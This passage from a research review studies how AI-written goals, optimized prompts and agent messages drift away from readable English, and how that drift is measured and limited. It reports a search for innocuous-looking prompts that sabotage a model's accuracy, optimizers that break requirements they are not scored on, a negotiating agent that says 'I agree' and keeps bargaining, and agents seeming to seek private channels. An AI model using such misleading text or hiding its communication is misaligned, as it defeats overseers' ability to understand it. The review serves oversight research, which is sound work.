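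Paraphrasing can also remove qualifications. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to paraphrase sentences from radiology reports and compared how certain the originals and paraphrases sounded. A Claude 4.5 model made 20 percent of the sentences sound more certain after one round of paraphrasing and 40 percent after five. If the same happens to goals, "test whether this change may help" could turn into a goal that assumes the change helps.

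Studies disagree on whether the wording itself settles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase sentences 15 times and found that they soon alternated between two similar versions. The alternation persisted when the researchers switched between prompts or models. However, each round used the most probable of ten candidates as the next input, which favours repetition. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, also saw short cycles when the model always chose the most probable next word. One model kept switching between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". But when GPT-4o-mini picked words with some randomness, between 66 and 76 percent of chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 of 500 steps.

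*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes long simulations in which several language models interact. The models' vocabulary kept growing, but the range of meanings narrowed quickly and was smaller than in Reddit discussions of the same topics. An agent's list of goals could likewise fill up with new phrases for a few familiar ideas.

LMA3 is better protected against drift than most of these chains because it stores its descriptions word for word and gets fresh text from the game in every episode. In the telephone game, each text replaces the one before it, so the original is lost after the first step. An agent that works mainly from its own notes would be closer to the telephone game.

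### Recent agents that set their own tasks

No published study appears to have measured how readable an agent's self-chosen goals remain over a long run, but several recent experiments show what such agents write.

The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* runs on Qwen3-4B, a small frozen model. It can read and write files, and it chooses each task after consulting a memory file that it wrote in earlier runs. When given no task, it chose to build a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for perfect numbers or square numbers. These are familiar programming-course exercises, common in the model's training data. The text remained clear, but the agent often repeated tasks. Sometimes it failed to record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result without the task, and then set itself the same task again. Its tasks were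 most varied when the prompt told it to store the task, the action and the outcome together. These observations are qualitative, and the paper doesn't count repeated tasks or test the text with readers.

An agent's notes to itself can also introduce new terms. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the model's final answer in each cycle was passed to the next as a private note to itself. In seven of the 18 runs, the agents mostly examined their own nature, and Szeider reports that such agents coined expressions like "cognitive parallax", "conceptual gravity" and "memory topology". The words are ordinary English, but a new reader would need the earlier notes to know what the agent meant.

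In seven other runs, the agents set up projects and used project-management terms such as "iteration" and "requirements". One of these agents, using OpenAI's o3, first planned to build a knowledge base, then became occupied with ant colonies and invented an algorithm it called SP-ACO. The meaning of this abbreviation is easier to recover than that of "conceptual gravity", because the agent had spelled it out and defined it in code. All the runs with GPT-5 and o3 turned into projects, while all the runs with Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy, so the kind of language that develops seems to depend heavily on the model. Ten cycles are too few to show whether the coined terms would multiply, settle or disappear.

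*OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents for longer and found that their unprompted messages became easier to tell apart by agent over time. The measure compares content, so the agents may simply have specialized in different subjects.

Some agents write very few goals. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), ten models received open-ended instructions and files from public service scenarios. Nearly all of them read the files, but about 80 percent of the runs were idle, and only 19 percent produced a piece of work or a self-chosen task. In about a third of the runs, the agent said it needed an instruction.

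## Goals and instructions improved by search: optimized prompts, human-like games and Habitats

LMA3's language model writes each goal once, and nothing later improves the wording. A search, by contrast, produces many versions of a text, scores them, keeps the best and builds new versions from those. This selects for high-scoring text even when no model's weights change, and the search discards a version that scores badly however clear it is. Whether the surviving texts are readable depends on what the score rewards and on what produces the new versions.

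Much of the evidence comes from experiments on prompts, the instructions that tell a language model what to do with its input. Engineers choose the task in these experiments, so the results apply to self-chosen goals only by analogy. The goal program generator and Habitats, by contrast, produce goal descriptions themselves.

### Prompts built token by token

*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses reinforcement learning to search for short prompts, because there are far too many to try them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) allows about 3 × 10²³ prompts of five tokens. A small language model picks the tokens one at a time, a second model carries out the task with the finished prompt, and the first model is rewarded according to the quality of the result.

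Deng and colleagues combine search with training. They keep the original weights of both models frozen, but insert a module of 3.1 million parameters into the model that writes the prompt, train only that module, and discard it once they have the prompt.

One task was to rewrite negative Yelp reviews as positive ones and the reverse. The reward measured how well the output kept the review's content and how strongly it had the desired tone. It did not depend on the wording of the prompt. In a second version, Deng and colleagues limited each position in the prompt to the 20 tokens that GPT-2, an ordinary language model, ranked most likely. The table compares both kinds of prompt with three written by people. The score, out of 100, combines the content, tone and fluency of the rewritten reviews.

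| Prompt | Example for making a review positive | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | "Here is a rewrite of the text, which is more positive" | 47.4 to 62.3 |
| Optimized freely | "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" | 58.9 to 62.8 |
| Optimized with likely tokens only | "I love my life (" | 46.0 to 47.4 |

Restricting the search to likely tokens made the prompts far more like ordinary English. Their perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, fell from about 254,000 to 82, but their score also fell by about 15 points. The best human-written prompt, which states the task in plain English, scored 62.3, almost as high as the best gibberish prompt. It is several times longer than the optimized prompts, so the 15-point loss may come from requiring fluency in a prompt too short to explain the task.

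The fluent prompts are not very informative either. "I love my life (" is nearly normal English, but nobody could tell from it that the model should rewrite a review. The gibberish is arguably more informative. Words such as "contrasts", "Difference" and "Compare" recur in the optimized prompts, so a reader might guess that the task involves comparing two versions of something, though not that the new version should be positive.

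Prompts optimized for one model often worked on others, even across two differently designed families, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They were therefore less specific to the two models that produced them than lever conventions are to agents that train together. Prompts from smaller models did as well or better on larger ones, while those from larger models lost much of their accuracy on smaller ones. The prompt "imentariesariesaryary" reached 80 percent accuracy when RoBERTa-large used it to sort news articles by topic, so a prompt's success with another model is not evidence that a person could read it.

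These were small models by later standards, and Deng and colleagues did not test GPT-3. However, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, report that searches for the prompt that makes a given answer most probable still consistently produce unintelligible strings. They attribute this to the way researchers pose the problem. They instead ask which prompts are probable given the answer. By Bayes' rule,

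P(prompt | answer) ∝ P(answer | prompt) × P(prompt).

The first factor on the right measures how well the prompt works, as in the older searches. The second can favour ordinary text, so it acts as an anchor. Nando Tezoh and colleagues report that their method finds prompts that are both effective and readable.

### Prompts rewritten by a language model

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, let a language model revise the whole prompt at once. The method keeps a pool of prompts and repeats these steps:

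1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on three training tasks.
2. Give a language model the prompt, a record of the attempts, their scores and any feedback in words, such as a list of documents that the system failed to find.
3. Have the model write a new version of the prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same three tasks. Add it to the pool if its average score is higher, and discard it otherwise.

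GEPA draws the next prompt to revise from those that score best in the pool on at least one validation task, which keeps the search from concentrating on a single early success.

One of the prompts instructed a model to write a second search query after a first search had found only part of an answer. It began as "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The optimized version is a long set of instructions with headings, which a newcomer can follow. One line reads "Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question or restating known facts from summary_1." Another part explains that if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should be about the region. The example given is the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, which is probably left over from a training question.

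GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score on six sets of tasks from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts that GEPA had optimized for Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model, still raised GPT-4.1 mini's score to 62.0.

The score in GEPA depends only on task performance, as it does in RLPrompt. The rewriting instruction calls for facts about the task and strategies that worked, but not for clear or short text. The readable wording therefore comes mainly from the rewriting model. It almost always writes sentences, so the search only selects among prompts that are already readable. Gibberish might score higher, but it is unlikely to enter the pool of candidates.

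The comparison between GEPA and RLPrompt is not controlled. GEPA uses much more capable models that can follow detailed instructions, gives them feedback in words and has no five-token limit. Any of these differences could favour readable prompts. GEPA's chains of rewrites are also short. In the run that Agrawal and colleagues illustrate in detail, the best prompt was candidate 11. A much longer search could reveal the tendencies Perez and colleagues saw when they repeatedly fed a model its own text.

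### Clear prompts with unexpected effects

Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding prompts that made a model do worse. The prompts could add information such as trivia, but had to keep everything needed for the task and could not contradict it. They tested this on 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The winning prompt still asked for an answer in a particular format, but also mentioned that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river, and that many mammals sleep with one eye open.

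The accuracy of GPT-5 Mini fell from 76 percent to 10 percent. In most cases, the model ended its response with the literal placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer, so the grader had no answer to check. Every sentence of the prompt is easy to read, but a person would be unlikely to predict this result. If an agent searched for goal descriptions in the same way, an overseer could understand each word and still be wrong about what the agent would do.

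Something similar can happen without anyone looking for harmful wording. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) tested GEPA and two other optimizers on questions that require combining several facts. The prompts told the model to output only a JSON object (a piece of structured data). Under the original prompt, 2.7 percent of outputs contained reasoning before the object. The figure was 38.9 percent with GEPA's prompts and 62.2 percent with another optimizer's, although these prompts still contained the instruction.

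The share of exactly correct answers rose from 19 to 62 percent with GEPA, and the added reasoning probably helped. The model didn't follow the original prompt perfectly either. It usually wrapped the JSON object in formatting marks, but a program can easily remove those. A person reading the optimized prompt still sees the JSON rule in plain English, but other parts of the prompt have made the model less likely to follow it.

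Agrawal and colleagues report the length of GEPA's prompts but no readability ratings. *PrefPO* (2026) includes a rubric that could provide some. A language model grades a prompt's readability from 0, for dense text that takes several readings, to 2, for natural writing that is easy to understand the first time. The rubric also covers how well the prompt specifies the task and how easy it would be to maintain. A designer could add a readability grade to the score used in a search. This would probably rule out "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", but not a clear prompt that misleads its reader.

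### Games scored for resembling human games

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) took almost the opposite approach in *Goals as reward-producing programs*. Their goal program generator makes random changes to goals and gives higher scores to versions that are more similar to goals people have invented. It is not an autotelic agent, because it invents goals without pursuing them, but the researchers also asked people how well they understood the machine-made goals, which is unusual.

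Davidson and colleagues first asked people online to explore a simulated child's bedroom, invent a single-player game with a scoring system, and describe it in English. They kept 98 games and excluded the rest, including six that were unclear or incomplete, so the examples are somewhat clearer than people's goals in general.

The researchers translated each game by hand into a small programming language made for the purpose. Every program has a section on how to play and a section on scoring, and some also describe how to set up the room or when the game ends. The most common building block, shown here with a ball as the object, is `(hold (and (not (agent_holds ball)) (in_motion ball)))`. It means the ball is moving while the player isn't holding it, as it does after a throw. Separate software can use a game's program to score a record of someone's play.

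To measure how human-like a game *g* is, the generator computes 89 features and adds them up with learned weights:

*f*(*g*) = *θ*₁*φ*₁(*g*) + … + *θ*₈₉*φ*₈₉(*g*).

Some features describe the size and structure of the program or detect redundant conditions. Others measure whether the parts of the game are related, or how often the human games contain similar sequences of code. Two check whether people did what the game requires in 382 recordings of play, which helps exclude physically implausible games.

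The weights come from a comparison with damaged games. For each human game, Davidson and colleagues made 1,024 copies in which they deleted a random part of the program and filled the gap with random code. The result usually obeys the grammar but makes less sense. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

−ln [exp *f*(human) / (exp *f*(human) + Σ exp *f*(damaged))],

where the sum runs over the damaged games in the comparison. With one damaged copy, this quantity is 0.69 if the two games score the same and 0.13 if the human game scores two points higher. It falls more and more slowly as the gap widens, so training concentrates on damaged games that still look nearly human.

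The search then fills an archive that has 2,000 places, each for a different type of game, based on features such as the kinds of throwing and stacking involved. It starts from random programs, not from the human games. In each step, the generator picks a stored game at random, changes part of it at random or combines it with another game, and scores the result. The new game enters the archive if its place is empty or if it scores higher than the game already there. A separate check excludes programs with faults that none of the human games have, such as naming an object and never using it.

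### What people thought of the games

Davidson and colleagues asked 100 people to rate games without telling them where the games came from. Each rater saw games invented by people, generated games of a type that at least one person had invented, and generated games of a type that no person had. They rated each game for seven qualities on five-point scales.

Generated games of familiar types were as easy to understand as the human ones, with an estimated difference of 0.001 points. The researchers found substantial differences in what the games required, so the generated games were not simply copies. Games of unfamiliar types were rated about one point lower than the human games for understandability and 1.4 points lower for human-likeness. Raters agreed with one another fairly little, so these averages are more reliable than the rating of any one game.

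The published examples suggest why the unfamiliar games were harder to understand. In one, the player is supposed to stack blocks and throw golf balls into a bin, but loses four points for every golf ball that lands there. In another, the player earns 40 points per dodgeball in the bin, multiplied by the number of credit cards or CDs in it. Each rule is readable, but it is hard to tell what the player should aim for. Familiar types of games also have small oddities. For example, one stacking game multiplies the number of finished stacks by an arbitrary constant.

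These descriptions are automatic translations of the programs into English, so the ratings presumably reflect how clear the games were after translation, and are weak evidence of whether a person could read the code. A low rating could result from a confusing game or a clumsy translation, and there is no way to tell which from the rating alone.

A random change to a program is no more likely than a random token to produce something a person would write. Unlike RLPrompt, Davidson and colleagues' method uses a grammar that guarantees well-formed programs, but when they sampled from the grammar without searching for a high score, the results were much worse. The learned score evidently contributed a great deal. Raters also found higher-scoring games easier to understand and more fun to play, even though the score was computed entirely from the programs.

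The human examples anchor the search strongly where they exist, but the 98 games cover only 47 of the 2,000 types in the archive. An autotelic agent that looks for new goals would soon be working mostly in the other 1,953. Raters also found the higher-scoring games less creative, which Davidson and colleagues attribute to the score favouring the most typical examples. Because the score never changes during the search, it can't adapt to goals that people would understand but that resemble nothing in the original collection.

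### Habitats and its survival rule

*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system with a population of goal descriptions, each a Python program that computes a reward. Each program has its own policy, trained to earn as much of that reward as possible. Language models with frozen weights write all the programs, and no person supplies a task.

The agents act in four simulated environments. One is a small card world in which an agent can hold one card and place cards in three positions on a table. The others are standard physics simulations of a cart with a pole, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged running body called Cheetah. One generation works as follows:

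1. Each new reward program gets a fresh policy, which trains for a fixed amount of time. Older policies stay as they are.
2. Every policy attempts every reward in the population. The results form a grid with one row per policy and one column per reward.
3. The survival rule decides which pairs of program and policy remain.
4. A language model called the Planner receives the survivors, their code, the grid and two summary figures. It chooses up to three parents for each new program and writes a directive in English that says what to change.
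5. A second language model, the Mutator, turns the directive into a Python program. If the program fails to run, the Mutator gets up to three more attempts.

Under the survival rule, a reward program and its policy survive only if the policy earns at least as much on that reward as every other policy and beats a policy that acts at random. Suppose a program rewards cards in ascending order. If its policy earns 80 points, the best of the other policies earns 70, and random play earns 5, the pair survives. If a policy trained for something else earns 85, the program and its policy are both removed.

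This rule doesn't take readability into account. Deleting all of a program's comments and replacing its variable names with meaningless letters wouldn't change the rewards it gives or its chance of survival. The rule doesn't penalize clear code either, so it creates no direct incentive for obscurity.

Readability depends instead on the Mutator's instructions, which call for reward functions that are as "SIMPLE and interpretable as possible", each with one clear objective, few components and comments that explain the strategy. Ignoring this advice doesn't affect whether a program survives. The Mutator also reads the parents' code, so confusing code may lead to more confusing code in the next generation. Another instruction forbids duplicating earlier programs, which could push the Mutator towards less familiar ideas as the simple ones run out.

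### More varied behaviour

The Planner's summary figures are quality and diversity. Quality measures how well each policy does on its own reward compared with the others. Diversity is the average distance between pairs of policies, based on their results across all the rewards. For example, two policies that score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two rewards have a distance of 1, while policies that score (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a distance of 0.2. Diversity depends only on behaviour, so an unusually worded program adds nothing to it if its policy behaves like the rest.

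The Planner is instructed to try radical changes when quality is high but diversity is low, and to ask for simpler rewards when quality is low and diversity is high. Bolouri and colleagues compared the full system with two variants, one without the Planner and one in which the Mutator wrote each program without seeing any parents.

| Version | Final diversity | Final quality | Win rate on new card tasks |
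|---|---|---|---|
| Habitats | 0.38 | 0.85 | 62% |
| No Planner | 0.22 | 0.82 | 53% |
| No Planner or parents | 0.16 | 0.75 | 47% |

The first two columns are averages over the four environments, with three runs in each. For the last column, an agent learned to combine 15 of the resulting policies and then competed with agents that had trained on each task from scratch for twice as long. The last column matters because the diversity figures come from different sets of rewards, so they aren't strictly comparable.

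A stronger language model increased diversity without reducing quality. In the card world, final diversity was 0.80 with Gemini 4 Argon and 0.49 with the standard model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. More capable models may therefore give overseers a wider range of goals to understand, even if each goal is well written.

### How readable the later objectives are

Bolouri and colleagues name and paraphrase many of the later objectives but publish no complete late-generation programs. They also don't report the length or readability of programs or directives over time. Their descriptions do show that objectives in the card world became more complicated. "The Sorting Table" rewards ascending cards. "The Stepping Stones" also requires equal gaps between them, and "The Consecutive Run" requires gaps of exactly one. Later programs include "Strict Divisibility Descent", in which each card must be smaller than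 the one before and divide it evenly, as in 8, 4, 2.

A person can understand these objectives once someone explains them, and can guess some of them from their names. "The Composite Arithmetic Solver", which combines products of factors with evenly spaced numbers, is harder to guess. The names and paraphrases also leave out any extra rewards in the programs that guide the policy towards the main objective.

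In the physics simulations, a short name can stand for a complicated reward. "The Trampoline Jumper" makes the Cheetah body jump on the spot. Its program rewards upward speed and height, and penalizes sideways movement, tilting, spinning and excessive effort. These terms may all be necessary, but the Mutator's instructions recommend a single simple reward. To predict the behaviour from the code, a reader would need to know how large each term is and how the terms trade off.

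The paper quotes only one directive in full, "Smooth Retro Runner: High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop". "Retro Runner" is a slightly odd way to say that the body should run backwards, but the rest makes the meaning clear, and the resulting policy did run backwards. Other directives may be harder to understand on their own. For example, the Planner's instructions suggest combining the strategies of two numbered agents, which can't be understood without those agents' programs.

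The survival rule might also favour complicated objectives indirectly. In one run, the policy trained on "The Composite Arithmetic Solver" did better on several simpler objectives, including "The Sorting Table" and "The Stepping Stones", than the policies trained on them, and the simpler pairs disappeared. If this happened regularly, the population would fill up with programs that are harder to read. But policies trained on simple objectives can also do well on more complicated ones. A policy trained on the plain "Three of a Kind" did well on "Prime Sum", which depends on prime numbers. Complicated rewards may also be harder to learn in the fixed training time, which would make them less likely to survive.

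A reward program scores behaviour by fixed rules, so its meaning can't shift, but its comments and names may not match what the code does. If a comment says that a program rewards a smooth run but the code mainly rewards speed, the policy will learn to be fast, and the program won't be penalised for the mistaken comment. Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge that automated objectives could reduce human oversight, and recommend that people approve them before any use outside simulation. Those people would have to check the code and the behaviour as well as the description.

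The main experiments ran for 15 generations in the card world and 6 in the physics simulations, and follow-ups ran for 30 and 10 respectively. These are short runs for studying a gradual loss of readability. Habitats saves the full history of reward code and the models' written reasoning, and the software is public, so researchers could run it for longer and have outside readers examine the programs from each generation.

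## Negotiation, translation and reference games: drift measured and first countermeasures

LMA3 and Habitats keep the weights of their language models frozen. Between 2017 and 2020, several research groups instead took models trained on human text and trained them further on success at a task, and the models' English changed. Their experiments gave some of the earliest measurements of language drift and the first methods for limiting it. The agents in these experiments used messages to help complete tasks set by engineers and did not choose their own goals, so the results apply to goal descriptions only by analogy.

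### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, built agents at Facebook that negotiate in English. Two players see the same collection of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the objects, which total 10 points for the whole collection. The players exchange messages until one marks that they have a deal, and then each separately enters who gets what. Each player scores the value of its share if the entries match, and both score zero if they conflict.

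Each agent first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. At this stage it wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. It then practised against another model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on the deal.

When Lewis and colleagues updated both agents in this way, the language diverged from English. They mention this in one sentence of their paper and give no measurements, but a sample later appeared in the press. One agent wrote "I can can I I everything else", and its partner replied with a sentence that repeated "to me" many times. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, suggested at the time that repetition could act as a number, so "the" written five times would mean five copies of an item. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translates a similar message as "I'll have three, and you have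 everything else." Both readings are plausible, but neither account includes a test of whether the agents used repetition consistently.

The researchers let only one agent learn and froze its partner, which kept the habits it had learned from human negotiations. The learning agent would gain no reward from a private code, because its partner couldn't learn it. They also added one round of training on human dialogues after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

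The English then stayed close to the original. Perplexity on people's messages rose from 5.47 for the imitating model to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. Lewis and colleagues point out that this increase might reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse language.

Some words still lost part of their meaning. The strongest agent combined reinforcement learning with planning. It drafted ten replies, simulated how the conversation might continue after each, and sent the one with the best expected score. This agent often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that in the human dialogues "I agree" usually comes near the end and the other side rarely keeps bargaining after it, so the agent predicted that the phrase would get its offer accepted. A frozen partner prevents the two sides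 from inventing a code together, but the learning agent can still exploit patterns in the partner's responses.

Practice against the frozen partner also carried over poorly to people. The agent trained with reinforcement learning but without planning beat the imitating model by 7.1 points to 4.2, but against people it averaged 4.3, slightly less than the imitating model's 4.7. The agent that also planned ahead reached a deal with people only 57 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the imitating model. Lewis and colleagues attribute this mostly to aggressive bargaining. The agents tended to rephrase the same demand at every turn, and some people preferred zero points to giving in.

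### The shutdown that did not happen

Facebook's team wanted agents that could talk to people, so it stopped the experiments in which the agents weren't using English normally and changed the training. A Facebook blog post described both the divergence and the remedy in June 2017. In July, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the agents down in alarm because they had invented their own language. Mike Lewis told Snopes, a fact-checking website, that there had been no panic and that the project was still running.

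The story resurfaced in February 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI systems, seemed to be asking for private channels. Kahn explains that the comparison is misleading because the 2017 agents drifted as reward changed their weights, while the Moltbook agents ran on models whose weights no longer changed. Their posts more likely echoed science fiction, ordinary requests for private messages on human forums, or their users' instructions.

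### French to German by way of English

Drift is hard to measure in a negotiation because nobody can say exactly which sentence the agent should have written. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* solves this by chaining two translation systems, one from French to English and one from English to German. The researchers first trained both systems on translated talks, then trained them together on picture captions that exist in all three languages. They rewarded the first system according to the probability that the second assigned to the correct German caption, while the second learned from the German captions directly. This joint training did not use the human-written English captions, so the researchers could later check the first system's English against them.

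The researchers scored both translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. A fall in the English score indicates drift. Without a length limit, the first system kept repeating the same words, so they capped each English message at the length of the French sentence.

They also tested two additions to the reward. One came from a language model trained on ordinary English and favoured probable sentences. The other came from a model that matches captions to images and favoured sentences that fit the picture belonging to the caption. With both, the reward was

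log *p*(German | English) + *β*₁ log *p*(English) + *β*₂ log *p*(picture | English),

where *β*₁ and *β*₂ set the weight of each addition. The results below are for a language model trained on Wikipedia.

| Training on the captions | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second system only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both systems, no constraint | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with the picture reward | 14.2 | 26.2 |
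| Both, with the language-model reward | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, with both rewards | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Without a constraint, the English score fell by more than half while the German score improved. One caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The first system translated it as "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The second system still produced a German sentence about an older man in black looking at the table, so it had learned to translate "teaching" as "man".

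Most of the improvement in German did not require drift. Training only the second system raised the German score by about 6 points and left the English unchanged. Letting the English change freely added another 2 points. The anchored systems scored higher still, so in this game the constraints improved the task score as well as the English. The researchers suggest that the constraints confined the messages to a more stable language.

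### Why fluent English lost the meaning

The language-model reward raised the English score by about 9 points, but it doesn't measure whether a sentence matches the French. In the paper's example, a message should mean two elephants and a lion, but "Democracy is a political system" would still score well under a language model because it is good English.

The experimental result was less extreme. The researchers counted how often the system reproduced words of each type from English reference sentences. The language-model reward helped a great deal with grammatical words but hardly at all with the words that carry most of the content.

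| Type of word | No constraint | Language-model reward | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiners, such as "the" | 57% | 72% | 74% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |

A language model gives high probability to common words, so a system rewarded for probable text can raise its reward by using more of them and leaving out specific ones. The system described an old man in a black jacket as "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by stray quotation marks, and the German also left out "black". Along with fluency, the system had picked up quotation marks, which are common in the texts used to train language models but rare in captions. Adding the picture reward made the system mention the black jacket again.

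The system with only the language-model reward scored slightly better on likelihood than the one with both rewards, but its English was further from the human captions, so someone monitoring only fluency would have preferred the wrong system.

The experiment also produced a real case of swapped words: one system trained without constraints came to use "punk" for "child", though nothing in the training data connects the two. It wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions whose English reference contains "child". For a child sitting on a rock, the English began "a punk sitting sitting on", while the German was entirely correct. The researchers still saw some swaps of this kind with the language-model reward, but fewer, and they saw none when they added pictures.

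For goal descriptions, the equivalent of the picture reward would be an outside judge that compares the text with the world. But a new goal describes something that hasn't happened yet, so the judge can only compare them after the agent has tried to achieve it. Used alone, the picture reward also did little for the English score, which suggests that checking meaning does not keep the wording natural.

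### Seeded iterated learning

The picture reward needs an image for every sentence. Lu and colleagues wanted a method that would work without extra data of this kind. They drew on research into how languages pass from one generation to the next. A learner who hears only a limited sample of a language tends to pick up its regular patterns and miss its quirks. Seeded iterated learning uses this effect to filter out drift:

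1. Start with a sender and a receiver that have learned from human text. These are the students. Copy them to make teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a fixed number of steps. Their language begins to drift.
3. Have the teacher sender write messages for many training situations.
4. Train the student sender briefly to reproduce those messages.
5. Freeze the student sender and train the student receiver to understand it.
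6. Copy the students to make new teachers, and repeat.

The student sender gets no direct reward and learns the task only from the teacher's messages. Because this imitation training is short, the student is more likely to learn regular patterns in the messages than irregular ones. In the translation game, each round had 4,000 steps of task training but only 200 steps of imitation.

Lu and colleagues first tried this in a toy game. Every object has five properties, each with five possible values, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 objects. The vocabulary has 25 words, one for each value of each property, and the sender describes an object in five words. If the words are numbered 1 to 25, property by property, the correct message for an object with the values (2, 5, 1, 3, 4) is 2, 10, 11, 18, 24. The task score is the share of properties that the receiver reconstructs correctly, and the language score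 is the share of words that the sender gets right.

The agents learned the correct language from only 10 objects, because with more they mastered the game and left no room for drift. They then practised on 30 others, and the researchers tested them on the remaining 3,085. The task score and the language score both started at around 65 percent. Ordinary task training raised both, but the task score ended higher, so the receiver was reconstructing some properties from the wrong words. Seeded iterated learning scored clearly higher on both.

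When each round had too little task training, the imitation phase kept interrupting what the teacher was learning, and when it had too much, the teacher had already drifted by the time it wrote its messages. Long imitation also lowered the language score when students copied the teacher's full probabilities for every word instead of its chosen words, presumably because they then copied its quirks as well.

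### Mixing human text into self-play

A simpler remedy is to keep showing the agents human text while they train on the task, as Lewis and colleagues did. The quantity to minimize is then

task loss + *α* × loss on human text,

and a larger *α* holds the agents closer to the human examples. Lu and colleagues compared this with their own method in the translation game. They added a test of meaning in which a separate model has to find the right picture among 20 from the English sentence alone. Guessing would succeed 5 percent of the time.

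| Method | English score | German score | Right picture found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before task training | 29.4 | 15.7 | 21.9% |
| Task training only | 14.5 | 27.1 | 9.7% |
| Human text, *α* = 0.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 | 13.6% |
| Human text, *α* = 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 23.7% |
| Human text, *α* = 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 | 21.7% |

When human text was mixed in, a small *α* let the English drift, but a large one lowered the German score by almost 3 points. Seeded iterated learning had the best German score and kept the English at its starting level, although mixing in human text with *α* = 1 preserved the meaning slightly better.

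Keeping the English close to the original system's also preserves that system's faults. The original system was weak and translated a caption about a man climbing a rock wall as "a man named after a rock man". After seeded iterated learning, it translated the same caption as "a man that the datawall of the datad". All the methods had trouble with rare words.

Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose between pairs of translations. When people could see the French sentence, they preferred each anchored system to the original about 60 percent of the time. When they saw only the English, they preferred the original, perhaps because it was more grammatical. Most of these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The systems trained only on the task clearly lost in both tests, and people preferred human captions to the output of every system.

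The protection lasts only as long as the method runs. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle of copying and imitation partway through and continued with ordinary task training, the English score immediately fell sharply, while the German score kept improving. An agent that keeps learning would therefore need this protection permanently.

Their appendix connects these remedies to KL divergence. If P is the model's distribution over sentences and Q is that of human text, then training on human text reduces the divergence of P from Q as measured on human sentences, KL(Q‖P). The reverse direction, measured on the model's own sentences, splits into two parts:

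KL(P‖Q) = −H(P) − E[log Q].

H(P) is the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the output is varied, and E[log Q] is the average log probability of the model's sentences under Q. Penalizing this divergence therefore rewards probable sentences, as the language-model reward does, but also rewards variety. In the translation game, where Q was a language model trained on captions, agents trained with the full penalty did worse than agents with no anchor. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the entropy term. Agents trained without that term did better than those with no anchor but still drifted more than those trained with seeded iterated learning. Later work on models that write their own tasks, such as Language Self-Play and R-Few, also uses KL penalties.

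The figures for mixing in human text somewhat overstate how well it works, because they come from the point in training at which the German was best. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, ran the same game for longer and found that the English suddenly and reproducibly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. A larger *α* delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and lowered the German score.

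Lu and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the directions in which the task and the human text pushed the sender's weights. These directions were unrelated at first but began to oppose each other around the time of the collapse. One possible reason is that the human text came from talks while the task used captions, which call for different language. They regard the link between this opposition and the collapse as a correlation and say the exact mechanism is unclear.

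Seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, and the trained sender wrote fluent sentences, but it had become worse at predicting what people write. When the researchers gave it French captions with human translations, it assigned the translations a lower probability than a sender trained with human text did.

The combined method trains the teacher on both the task and human text, but trains the student only on the teacher's messages, so the student is never under both opposing pressures at once. It avoided the late collapse, matched the other methods in German and ended with the highest English score. It also predicted human translations better than seeded iterated learning alone, though not as well as the sender trained directly with human text. Adding human sentences to the student's training data instead was unstable and needed a lot of tuning.

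A long-running agent that writes its own goals could also fail late in the same way. An anchor that works for the first 100,000 steps may not work for the next 100,000, and an evaluation that stops when the task score peaks would miss the change.

### Choosing among sentences from a frozen model

All these methods change the weights of the model that writes the text. Lazaridou and colleagues compared that approach with one that leaves the weights unchanged. In their two-picture game, the speaker starts from a captioning model, which can describe the target picture but does so without taking the other one into account.

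In the alternative method, the captioning model stays frozen and suggests 20 sentences about the target picture. A second, smaller component learns from reward which of them to send. The simpler version scores each sentence by how well it fits the pair of pictures. Another version estimates how a listener would respond:

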